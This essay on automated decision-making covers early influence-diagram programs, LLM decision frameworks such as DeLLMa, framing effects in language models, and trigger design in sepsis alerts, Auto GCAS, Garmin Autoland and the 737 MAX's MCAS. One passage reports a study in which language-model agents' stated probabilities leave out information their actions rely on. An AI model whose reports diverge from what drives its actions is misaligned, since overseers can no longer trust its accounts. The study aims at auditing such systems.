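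Wellman's SUDO-PLANNER, a program for planning medical treatment, records only whether one thing makes another more or less likely, not by how much. For a patient with a bulge in the main abdominal artery, it starts with a single link between a larger bulge and a worse outcome. It then replaces that link with a chain in which a larger bulge makes rupture more likely and rupture makes death more likely, and it adds surgery as something that affects rupture. If the directions of these effects are enough to determine the answer, it can conclude that surgeons should operate above some size, but it can't calculate that size.

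These programs build each diagram from scratch. *Probabilistic Conceptual Network*, from the same period, describes the opposite method of drawing one comprehensive diagram and cutting it down for each case. The paper proposes a compromise, a library of small local diagrams, because people find these easier to assess than a huge one.

### The closed world

ALTERID takes over much of one of the analyst's seven jobs, finding the relevant knowledge, and part of another, listing the options. People still write the probabilities and decide what to value. They also start the program, so they still have to notice that an engine or a patient needs attention. Medical work of the time divided the labour similarly. *Graph-Grammar Assistance for Automated Generation of Influence Diagrams* describes a system that turns a patient's list of concerns into a diagram without numbers, to which decision analysts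 then add the probabilities and utilities.

The harder problem is what the diagram omits. Wellman and colleagues call a finished model "effectively a closed world", so leaving a factor out is justified only if the factor is unimportant. They thought keeping potentially relevant factors out was perhaps the greatest difficulty in automated construction, because in medicine almost any event connects to any other by some path. Breese had proved that ALTERID's networks include every relevant proposition if the knowledge base meets certain consistency conditions, but such a proof covers only what the knowledge base contains. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* states the method's assumption that anything in the knowledge base but not in the constructed diagram is irrelevant to the decision.

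If a mechanic has just spilled oil on the hot engine, heavy smoke is weak evidence of a bearing fault. But if no stored statement mentions spilled oil, the program still returns 60% and recommends a replacement, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

Sensitivity analysis, which means varying an assumption to see whether the recommendation changes, is a partial remedy used by decision analysts. Because almost anything might be relevant to a decision, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, recommend asking whether each possible addition to a model is likely to change the decision. A program can run this check by itself on the numbers it has. In the engine example, the model sets the share of engines with a bearing fault at 2%, and replacement after heavy smoke remains the better choice unless that share is below about 0.9%. The program can therefore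 do part of another of the analyst's jobs, questioning the numbers. But it can't vary the spilled oil, because the model doesn't include it.

Contradictions in a knowledge base are also more serious without an analyst. The knowledge base may hold several models of one fault at different levels of detail, and a person can look at the alternatives and choose. Wellman and colleagues noted that a system deciding autonomously needs some mechanism to resolve the contradictions. In 1992 they judged that no existing system was ready for routine use, and that it was largely untested whether people could write broad enough knowledge bases.

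### DeLLMa

Language models seem to avoid that last obstacle because nobody has to write the knowledge base. A model's training text probably describes oil dripping on a hot engine, but its output may not include that possibility when it matters.

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use a language model as a decision analyst. The user supplies a goal, a list of possible actions and some background documents. The model names the unknown factors that could affect the goal, suggests a few values for each, and rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The software converts these ratings into probabilities and uses them to sample possible futures. The model then ranks combinations of an action and a future by how well they serve the goal, and a standard statistical method converts the rankings into utilities. Finally, ordinary code calculates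 the expected utility of each action.

In their main test, Liu and colleagues asked which fruit a farmer should plant to earn the most in the following year, given a US government report from September 2021. Each combination of two or more of the seven fruits was a separate problem, making 120 in all. With GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), DeLLMa chose the best fruit in 73.3% of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 33.3% when asked directly. Picking at random would have scored about 30%. In a similar test with stocks, DeLLMa scored 64.2% and o1-preview 35.0%. The researchers found that models asked directly tended to repeat the sentiment of the background report and did not work through what would happen if conditions changed.

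The test is narrow because all 120 problems depend on one ranking of seven fruits in one year. Someone who knew only the top fruit would get 63 right. The models are also several generations old as of late 2026, so the percentages don't show how current models perform.

In a supplementary test, Liu and colleagues took a version of DeLLMa that drew fewer samples and replaced the model's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value. GPT-4 went from 72 correct answers to 70, and Google's Gemini 1.5 (2024) from 57 to 55. Only Anthropic's Claude 3 (2024) dropped much, from 49 to 39. The forecasts made little difference for two of the three models, which fits the older finding that a rough method can do well inside a good frame. In DeLLMa, though, the user provides the most doubtful part of the frame, the list of actions. A ward doctor who entered "treat" and "hold off" would get a careful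 comparison of the two, but the procedure has no step that would add "test first".

### Who poses the question?

Two later systems use a language model to build more of the decision's structure, but both need to be given the question. *DecisionFlow* (2025) starts from a description of the situation, a question about what to do and a set of constraints. The language model extracts the variables and attributes that matter, then looks for the option with the highest utility. *Doc2AHP* (2026) builds a tree of criteria and their weights from documents, and a language model then scores each alternative against each criterion.

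Some of the newest work focuses on answering well after someone has framed the decision. The models in *Large Decision Models* (2026) receive a question and the allowed answers at run time and return a probability for each answer in a single step. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes an example of choosing between paying 50 for certain and running a 20% risk of losing 300. The expected loss from the risk is 60, so paying is better. To pose the choice this way, someone must already have done everything that the ward's analyst had to do before the arithmetic.

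*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) proposes going further, with a group of AI agents that represent different stakeholders and identify the options and criteria themselves. A worked exchange in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) shows what can go wrong. A language model drafted 20 sensible yes-or-no questions for a decision, about eligibility, capacity, compliance and similar matters. When it sorted them into a hierarchy that would rule out hopeless cases early, it first replaced the original questions with vaguer ones. Asked how to combine the answers, it resorted to rules such as "yes if at least two out of three are yes", without justifying the threshold.

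Such a rule ignores how much each answer matters, as a simple count of arguments does. Part of the problem is that it reads like a clinical guideline. The exchange is a single case, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

### The same facts in other words

A sound frame should lead to the same decision when somebody rewords the problem without changing the facts. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with four scenarios. In one, an outbreak threatens 600 people. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In the reworded version, 400 people will die for certain under the safe programme. The other scenarios concerned a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire.

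A model could open a limited number of information cards about the two options before choosing. The table gives the wording gap, which is how many percentage points more often the model chose the safe option when the text described gains than when it described losses.

| Model and release | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 41 | 15 | 6 |
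| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025 version) | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Without cards giving extra information, Llama 4 Maverick took the safe option 84% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other. The cards usually narrowed the gap between wordings, but GPT-4o-mini's gap ended up slightly wider. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so part of the narrowing may have come from pushing models towards the safe option rather than making them less sensitive to wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, which is a concern for using such models in hospitals.

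All six models are older and answered without a reasoning step. Newer kinds of model appear to do better. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame while reasoning models were not. It would therefore be wrong to treat the gaps in the table as a fixed property of language models. But the outbreak puzzle states both options and the odds, so a model that does the arithmetic can see that the two versions match, which is rarely so easy with a patient's notes.

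Other tests have found large framing effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on two versions of a voting problem that it treats as logically equivalent. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. The problem set individual risk against a group's interest, which makes it quite different from a clinical or engineering decision.

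A study of high-stakes advice by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which Chandramouli and Gernand also summarise, is closer to practice. Across seven models, switching between gain and loss wording for the same probability changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets of prompts. Most of the changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and outright reversals were less common. Converting the probabilities to a standard form beforehand reduced the effect.

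### Stated probabilities and actual choices

The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a 70% chance of infection means a 30% chance of no infection. DeLLMa enforces this by rescaling, which can hide contradictions in the model's estimates. If a model called both infection and its absence "very likely", for example, each would come out at 50%. DeLLMa also treats the unknown factors as independent to simplify computation, so it would ignore the link between a drought and a poor harvest.

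A system's stated probabilities can obey the rules of probability and still have little to do with its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this mismatch in simplified diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then gave it the same case in a separate conversation and asked it to act. Suppose a model estimates 20% for each of a hundred patients and treats half of them. If the treated patients have the condition more often than the untreated ones, the model had information that its 20% estimate left out.

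A model that acted and answered at random would pass this test, so the experimenters added another, which requires the model's actions to shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. They found that the stated probabilities demonstrably left out some of what the models acted on, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to audit such a system, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate. The experimenters, not the models, also chose the question.

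The utilities are harder to check. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice can be consistent with different values, depending on the beliefs behind it. A model that withholds antibiotics may put the chance of infection at 5% and treat a missed infection as ten times as bad as needless treatment. Or it may put the chance at 20% and treat a missed infection as only three times as bad. The first ratio matches the values of the ward's doctors, while the second would leave more infected patients untreated. The paper therefore elicits the model's probabilities as well as its choices and infers its utilities from both.

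### Are people any better?

One defense of language models is that human analysts have the same faults. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains reverses many people's preferences. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. The two groups of scenarios covered different topics and came in a fixed order, so the difference is not purely an effect of wording and can't be compared directly with the models' gaps.

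People also disagree about values. DeLLMa reports that its authors agreed with one another 77.5% of the time when they compared pairs of outcomes by hand, and that GPT-4's rankings agreed with them 70.4% of the time.

The reply is fair but incomplete. Henrion and colleagues regard the biases of unaided judgment as central to the case for decision analysis, so showing that a model shares them is a reason to apply decision analysis to its judgments too. One model with one prompt could also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases a day, whereas doctors on different shifts will word a problem differently and make different mistakes.

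Some of that discipline is easy to automate. Chandramouli and Gernand advise testing the specific model and prompt with the question worded in more than one way. A system could do this during use and refer the decision to a person whenever the answers differ. Rewording would not have helped the doctor who forgot about testing, because every version of the question would contain the same two options. It also would not add information missing from the notes. A nurse who sees a new rash on the feverish patient's arm has a reason to suspect the drug, but a program that reads only the notes lacks that evidence until somebody records the rash.

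## When should a system start and end a decision by itself?

ALTERID builds a diagram when a user asks for one, and DeLLMa works on a goal that somebody has typed in. A system without an analyst needs a trigger, a condition that makes it open a decision procedure by itself, and a way to tell when the procedure has gone far enough. Fox and Krause used a single condition for both, but it doesn't account for the resources needed to open a decision, and accounting for them is most of the difficulty on a busy ward.

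### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | On the ward | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed condition | Temperature rises above 38.5 °C | An elderly patient can have a severe infection without a fever |
| Predicted risk above a threshold | A score built from pulse, age and blood tests passes a set value | The score may suit the hospitals that supplied the data better than this one |
| Goal at risk | Blood pressure is still acceptable but at its present rate of fall will be too low in 20 minutes | The forecast may be wrong about how the patient will change |
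| A person's silence | Nobody has responded to an abnormal result within an hour | The doctor may have seen it and judged it harmless |

Silence differs from the other triggers because it is evidence about a person, not about the patient or the machine. Someone who does nothing may be unconscious, busy or content. Designers often combine silence with another trigger, so that the system acts only if a warning goes unanswered.

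### What an alarm is worth

A decision is worth opening when the expected gain from deciding now, compared with carrying on as before, exceeds the cost of the interruption and the computation:

expected utility of the best action − expected utility of carrying on > cost of interruption + cost of computation

Computation usually uses few resources, but an interruption takes a nurse away from another patient or, if the system acts alone, disturbs something that may have been going well.

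In practice, a system can run a rough check all the time that takes little computation, such as an alarm, and do the full analysis only for the cases the check picks out. This avoids the rule's apparent circularity, because the system doesn't have to do the full analysis to learn whether it is worth starting.

Suppose a hospital runs an infection alarm on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom are infected. The alarm goes off for 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and stays quiet for 90% of uninfected ones (its specificity).

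| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are true, so a patient whose alarm goes off has a 14% chance of infection. The alarm goes off for 80% of infected patients and only 10% of uninfected ones, but uninfected patients outnumber infected ones by 49 to 1, so most alarms are false.

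An alarm can be worth acting on even when six out of seven are false, because the 14% chance that it is correct is above the 1/11 (about 9%) at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Giving antibiotics to all 114 patients without examining them would gain 16 × 10 − 98 × 1 = 62 units, or 0.54 units per patient. Using the quick test described earlier before treating is better, with an expected utility of 8.1*p* − 0.3, or 0.84 units per patient at 14%. Opening the decision is therefore worthwhile as long as each interruption reduces utility by less than 0.84 units.

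Without the alarm, neither treating a patient nor testing first would be worth doing, because at a 2% chance of infection their expected utilities are −0.78 and −0.14, respectively. The alarm identifies a small group of patients for whom a closer look is worthwhile.

This calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent of the alarm's. If both rely heavily on pulse, and a patient's pulse is fast because of pain, a positive test adds little evidence to the alarm.

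### When to stop

The matching rule for stopping is that the system should end a decision when more information would be worth less than the time and resources needed to get it. Information has value only if it could change what happens next.

Suppose the quick test comes back positive for one of the 114 patients. Her chance of infection rises from 14% to 57%. A second, independent test of the same kind would be pointless, because even a negative result would leave her risk at 22%, still well above the treatment threshold. The program should stop testing and treat her.

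If the first test is negative, her chance falls to 3.5%. This time a second test could change the decision, since a positive result would raise her chance to about 22%. But that result is unlikely, so the second test is worth only 0.18 units on average. Its delay and discomfort amount to a loss of 0.2 units, so the program should stop testing and hold off. The difference is only 0.02 units, and a test with slightly less delay or discomfort would be worth doing.

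When a system waits for more information, the delay is often the largest source of harm. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), studies have associated each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. A sensible program would therefore decide on treatment before the blood culture result arrives, and reopen the decision when it does. A stopping rule needs to be paired with a trigger that reopens a decision when new information undermines it.

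### What hundreds of alarms do to staff

The sum for a single alarm treats the cost of an interruption as fixed. It isn't. At the same error rates, the hospital that asks the infection question 9,600 times a day would get about 940 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check, that would come to 157 hours of work, or about 20 full eight-hour shifts. (Real errors are not independent from hour to hour. The same few patients set off the alarm repeatedly, which spends less time on new cases but may be even more irritating.)

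Staff who find that six alarms in seven are false may reasonably start to pay less attention. If they dismiss half of the alarms unread, the effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, and the benefit halves. A hospital that lowers its alarm threshold to catch more infections could therefore catch fewer, if the extra false alarms lead staff to ignore more alarms.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

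Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis from a patient's record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospitalised patients, 2,552 of whom had sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 patients, about 12% of whom had sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

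An alert helps most when the staff have not already noticed the problem. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, or one in every 38 patients it flagged (about 3%), so by that measure it was a much weaker trigger than its 12% suggests.

Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He considers Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise and not very clinically meaningful.

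The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, which would be a design fault in any trigger. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert was partly based on the doctor's own suspicion. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two Houston emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

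Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits flagged by the new version involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. When the new version caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture.

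The new version is clearly better, but it still produces many alerts for each case it catches. It calculates a score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study also counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it would have missed cases that nobody recognised.

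*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports results close to those of the invented ward. Among 31,951 hospital stays at three Massachusetts hospitals, 3.3% involved sepsis. The second version, without local tuning, had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or six false alerts for each true one. Those figures are based on the highest score in each stay. When the researchers instead judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

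Hospitals often mute repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate. In the Massachusetts data, the same mute left the model barely better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts were silencing later, correct ones for the same patients. Muting is a poor stopping rule because it ends the decision for eight hours whatever happens to the patient. A better rule would reopen the decision if the patient deteriorated sharply.

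Neither study measured whether patients did better, but a trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) provides some evidence that they can. The researchers randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual sepsis care or to usual care plus a sepsis warning that also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was about 40 minutes shorter in the second group, and those patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial took place in one emergency department, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much to the benefit as the warning did. Still, the results suggest that an imperfect alarm can help when someone is assigned to respond to it.

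### A fighter jet that waits until the last moment

Unlike a sepsis alert, which leaves the action to a doctor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft itself. Lockheed Martin developed it with the US Air Force and NASA, and F-16 fighters have carried it since 2014. It protects pilots who black out under heavy acceleration, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

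Because the system cannot detect any of these conditions directly, it repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system does not intervene while the escape path clears the ground by a safe margin. It acts when the jet is about to lose its last workable escape path. A pilot who knew where the ground was would normally have pulled up by then, so the lack of a pull-up is good evidence that the pilot will not act.

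This is a goal-at-risk trigger combined with silence from the pilot. It works well because waiting does no harm until the last chance to escape is about to pass, and it gives the pilot more time to respond. On a ward, however, an infected patient gets worse while the program gathers evidence.

The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and steep on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that took control during a normal attack run. The pilot can also override a recovery, and regains control once the aircraft is climbing clear.

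Auto GCAS has saved more than ten pilots. In a declassified cockpit recording from Arizona, a student pilot passes out in a hard turn and his F-16 dives at more than 600 knots. His instructor shouts at him to recover, and the system rolls the jet upright and pulls it out of the dive as he regains consciousness. Saves like this are easy to count, but unnecessary activations get much less publicity, so the public record is a better guide to the system's benefits than to its false-alarm rate. The system's accuracy depends on the terrain map and on the jet's estimate of its own position.

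### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button. It can also start automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, after the autopilot has had to level out unstable flight, or after a long period without pilot input, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024).

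The pressure trigger has two stages. When the cabin loses pressure, a separate mode turns the aircraft and descends, by default to 15,000 feet. If nobody has cancelled that mode by the time the aircraft levels off, Autoland activates. After any automatic activation, Autoland waits two minutes for someone to cancel before it starts flying to an airport. The pilot can still cancel at any later time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

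A system should not simply wait for a pilot to ask for help, because lack of oxygen impairs judgment and a pilot may feel fine minutes before losing consciousness. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) explains in its report on a 2023 crash that oxygen-starved people find it harder to recognise their own impairment.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew itself to an airport near Denver and landed safely. It was Autoland's first use in a real emergency.

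On the way, Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious. This was a reasonable inference from the low pressure and the lack of a cancellation, but the pilots had chosen to leave Autoland engaged, watch it, and take over if it went wrong. In a statement reported in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator attributed that choice to cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems.

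Autoland had no way to represent that choice. The Civil Aviation Authority's list of its programmed radio messages includes none for a crew that is awake and supervising. The Air Current reports that the pilots could speak only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the system. Given what they had heard, the controllers reasonably treated the aircraft as one without a working radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

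Autoland's benefit depends on the pilots actually being incapacitated, so the false belief that they were could have done more harm than it did. Garmin's head of aviation told The Air Current that a flight that loses its crew has a low chance of ending well, and regulators therefore accepted lower reliability from Autoland than they require of the automatic landing systems in airliners. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland lands safely 99% of the time. It would greatly improve the chances of a passenger who cannot fly and whose pilot is unconscious. But if two capable pilots would land safely 99.9% of the time, using Autoland instead would make a crash ten times as likely.

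The King Air's crew may have sensibly judged that their own odds were worse than usual that afternoon. In *He Says, She Says*, flying instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the flight. Joe Casey calls it a successful deployment but not a "save", because he thinks the crew would have coped without Autoland, and he worries that pilots will learn to push buttons when they should be flying. Deanna Casey defends the crew's decision as correct, though not the only correct one, and expects future training to encourage conscious pilots to switch the system off.

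Autoland also cannot reconsider some things once it has begun. It does not detect other aircraft and will not abandon a landing if something blocks the runway, and some older software may choose a closed runway. A human pilot can abandon a landing until the last few seconds. Autoland relies on controllers to keep the runway clear, as they did in December.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it was investigating the flight, and the NTSB was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. No official report appears to be public as of October 2026, so the account of what happened in the cockpit rests mainly on the operator's statement. By then Autoland was in more than 2,500 aircraft, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation. The system evidently rarely activates at random. But in the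 only recorded emergency, it broadcast a false statement about the pilots, and a single case cannot show how often that will happen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much worse trigger. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

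On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS began pushing the nose down soon after take-off, when the wing flaps were retracted. The captain corrected it with the trim switches on his control column, which stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

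The crew could have cut power to the tail's trim motor with two switches. Pilots flying the same Lion Air aircraft the previous evening had done this and landed safely. But it was hard to think of, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the crew had to work out which of many possible faults they were dealing with while facing several warnings at once.

MCAS also had a bad stopping rule. Each time the captain pulled the nose back up, his correction was evidence that the system was wrong, but MCAS was designed to respond by resetting and activating again. After a few corrections, the most likely explanation was a bad sensor.

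The FAA approved Boeing's redesign of MCAS in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It can activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can no longer push the nose down so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the column.

### What separates good triggers from bad ones

| | Evidence for starting | Authority | Cancellation | If the trigger is wrong |
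|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Many readings, some of which may reflect the doctor's own suspicion | Can only warn | Dismiss the alert | Wasted time, and less attention to the next alert |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path, terrain map and no pull-up by the pilot | One recovery manoeuvre | Override from the cockpit | A sudden climb |
| Autoland | Low cabin pressure and no cancellation | The rest of the flight | One button, which returns everything to the pilot | A landing that capable pilots might have flown better, and a closed airport |
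| Original MCAS | One sensor | Repeated nose-down movements | Two switches, for a function missing from the manual | A dive |

Independent evidence matters most when the system has a lot of authority. One unreliable reading is tolerable in an alert that a nurse can check, but not in a system that can put an airliner into a dive. Adding inputs helps only if they fail for different reasons. Epic's first model had many inputs, but one was the doctor's own antibiotic order, which gave the doctor no new information. Similarly, two sensors with the same manufacturing fault could both report the same wrong angle.

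Limiting a system's authority reduces the harm from a false start, but it can also reduce the benefit. Autoland would be useless to a lone passenger if it handed back control after one manoeuvre. It needs broad authority, which makes the cancel button more important and an error in assessing the pilot more harmful. The King Air flight suggests that pilots should also be able to cancel some of Autoland's functions without cancelling all of them. Pilots who were content to let it fly could then at least have used the radio normally.

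Whether a wrong trigger leads to a safe result depends partly on what happens when the system does nothing. Boeing could make MCAS switch itself off when its sensors disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If Autoland stayed off in every doubtful case, it would leave some passengers with an unconscious pilot. If a ward alarm did the same, some infections would go untreated. Designers of systems like Autoland and ward alarms have to accept some false starts, and how many they should accept depends on how much harm a missed emergency would do.

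## How are decisions classified, and which may a system take alone?

Once a trigger opens a decision, the system has to work out what kind of decision it is and whether to take it without a person. Designers sort decisions into classes for both purposes. Some classes determine the method, meaning the knowledge, options and criteria the system will use, and others determine who decides. One label can determine both, which makes a wrong label especially dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian and its software mislabelled the collision as a side impact. Because of that label, the car began a manoeuvre that dragged her along the road, without waiting for anyone's approval.

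### Classes that select a method

Fox and Krause arranged their decision templates in a hierarchy, with the general decision at the top. Each class below it, such as "diagnosis", inherits its slots and fills them in its own way, so a programmer who adds a new class needs to write only what is specific to it.

Suppose the clip on the ward patient's finger suddenly shows a dangerously low blood oxygen of 70% while she is chatting comfortably with a visitor. Because the reading is abnormal and has no known cause, the program opens a diagnosis and compares pneumonia with a clot in the lung. But the clip has most likely slipped. Looking into that is a different class of decision, an equipment check, which requires knowledge of how sensors fail and starts with the very easy step of putting the clip back on properly.

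Both classes fit the same reading, so the program must weigh the harm from each possible mistake as well as the probability of each class. Mistaking a loose clip for lung failure wastes a few minutes, but the reverse mistake could kill the patient. It is sensible to check the clip, which takes seconds, and keep the diagnosis open meanwhile.

A misclassified decision is also harder to detect than a wrong answer. A program that wrongly favours pneumonia may correct itself when the chest X-ray comes back clear, but one that has wrongly treated the decision as a diagnosis will keep collecting evidence about the lungs and none about the clip.

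### Simple, automatable and complex decisions

Military planners have sorted decisions by whether a machine could take them over. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, describe three classes from a 1999 NATO code of practice on command and control:

| Class | What defines it | Role of the machine | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Once the facts are known, there is no real alternative | Can take the decision over | Reorder a drug when stock runs low |
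| Automatable | The facts would settle it, but they are not yet available | Can at least watch for the moment to decide and work out the effects of each option | Start a prepared plan if the culture grows bacteria |
| Complex | Knowing the facts does not settle it | Can only support the person | Choose between a risky operation and comfort care |

Tolk and Kunde are not entirely consistent about automatable decisions. In their definition, machines help the decision maker, but they conclude that decision support systems can take over both simple and automatable decisions. The difference matters because a prepared plan depends on a correct check that it is time to use it.

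They also sort decisions by whether they stand alone or form part of a larger plan, whether they are routine or a response to a single event, and how much the decision maker knows about what may happen. Each time, they find that mathematical methods help most with well-defined, routine decisions made under certainty, while commanders most need help with the other kinds.

The NATO classes measure how difficult a decision is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Boeing's MCAS made a decision that looked simple. If the nose was too high, the system pushed it down, and once the angle was known there was no alternative to weigh. But its only sensor gave the wrong angle, and the aircraft dived. A decision is simple only if the system's information is reliable, so its class can change when a sensor fails.

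### Four functions and ten levels

"Automated" is also too imprecise a word for a system that does some parts of a decision and leaves others to people. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Two systems described earlier show how widely the degree of automation can vary across these functions.

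| Function | Sepsis alert | Emergency Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Software reads the record, much of which staff typed in | Aircraft's own sensors and data links |
| Analyse it | Software calculates a risk score | Software works out where the aircraft can land |
| Select a decision | Doctor | Software |
| Carry it out | Staff | Software |

The model's degrees of automation are based on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Autoland's two-minute wait after an automatic activation is an example of level 6.

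Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge a design first by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action, rather than simply aim for a higher level of automation. The levels describe the official arrangement, however, and practice can drift away from it. If a doctor approves every suggestion within two seconds, a system officially at level 5 is operating close to level 7.

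### Authority that depends on the state of the plant

The right level may also change from hour to hour. *Development of an Automated Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2014) describes a controller for small nuclear reactors, designed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The operator's involvement depends on how far the plant has moved from normal running. The last row of this table describes the separate protection system that shuts the reactor down.

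| State of the plant | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Decides and acts | Sees status information |
| Alert | Chooses an action, carries it out and reports it | Learns of it afterwards |
| Alarm | Chooses an action and waits | Approves or refuses |
| Safety limit reached | Shuts the reactor down automatically | Has no part in the decision |

As the danger grows, authority passes from the machine to a person and then back to the machine. In normal operation, the machine decides because a wrong adjustment does little harm and the controller can correct it. During an alarm, a person decides because the stakes are higher and there is still time to think. At the safety limit there is no time, so the machine carries out a response that engineers chose years earlier.

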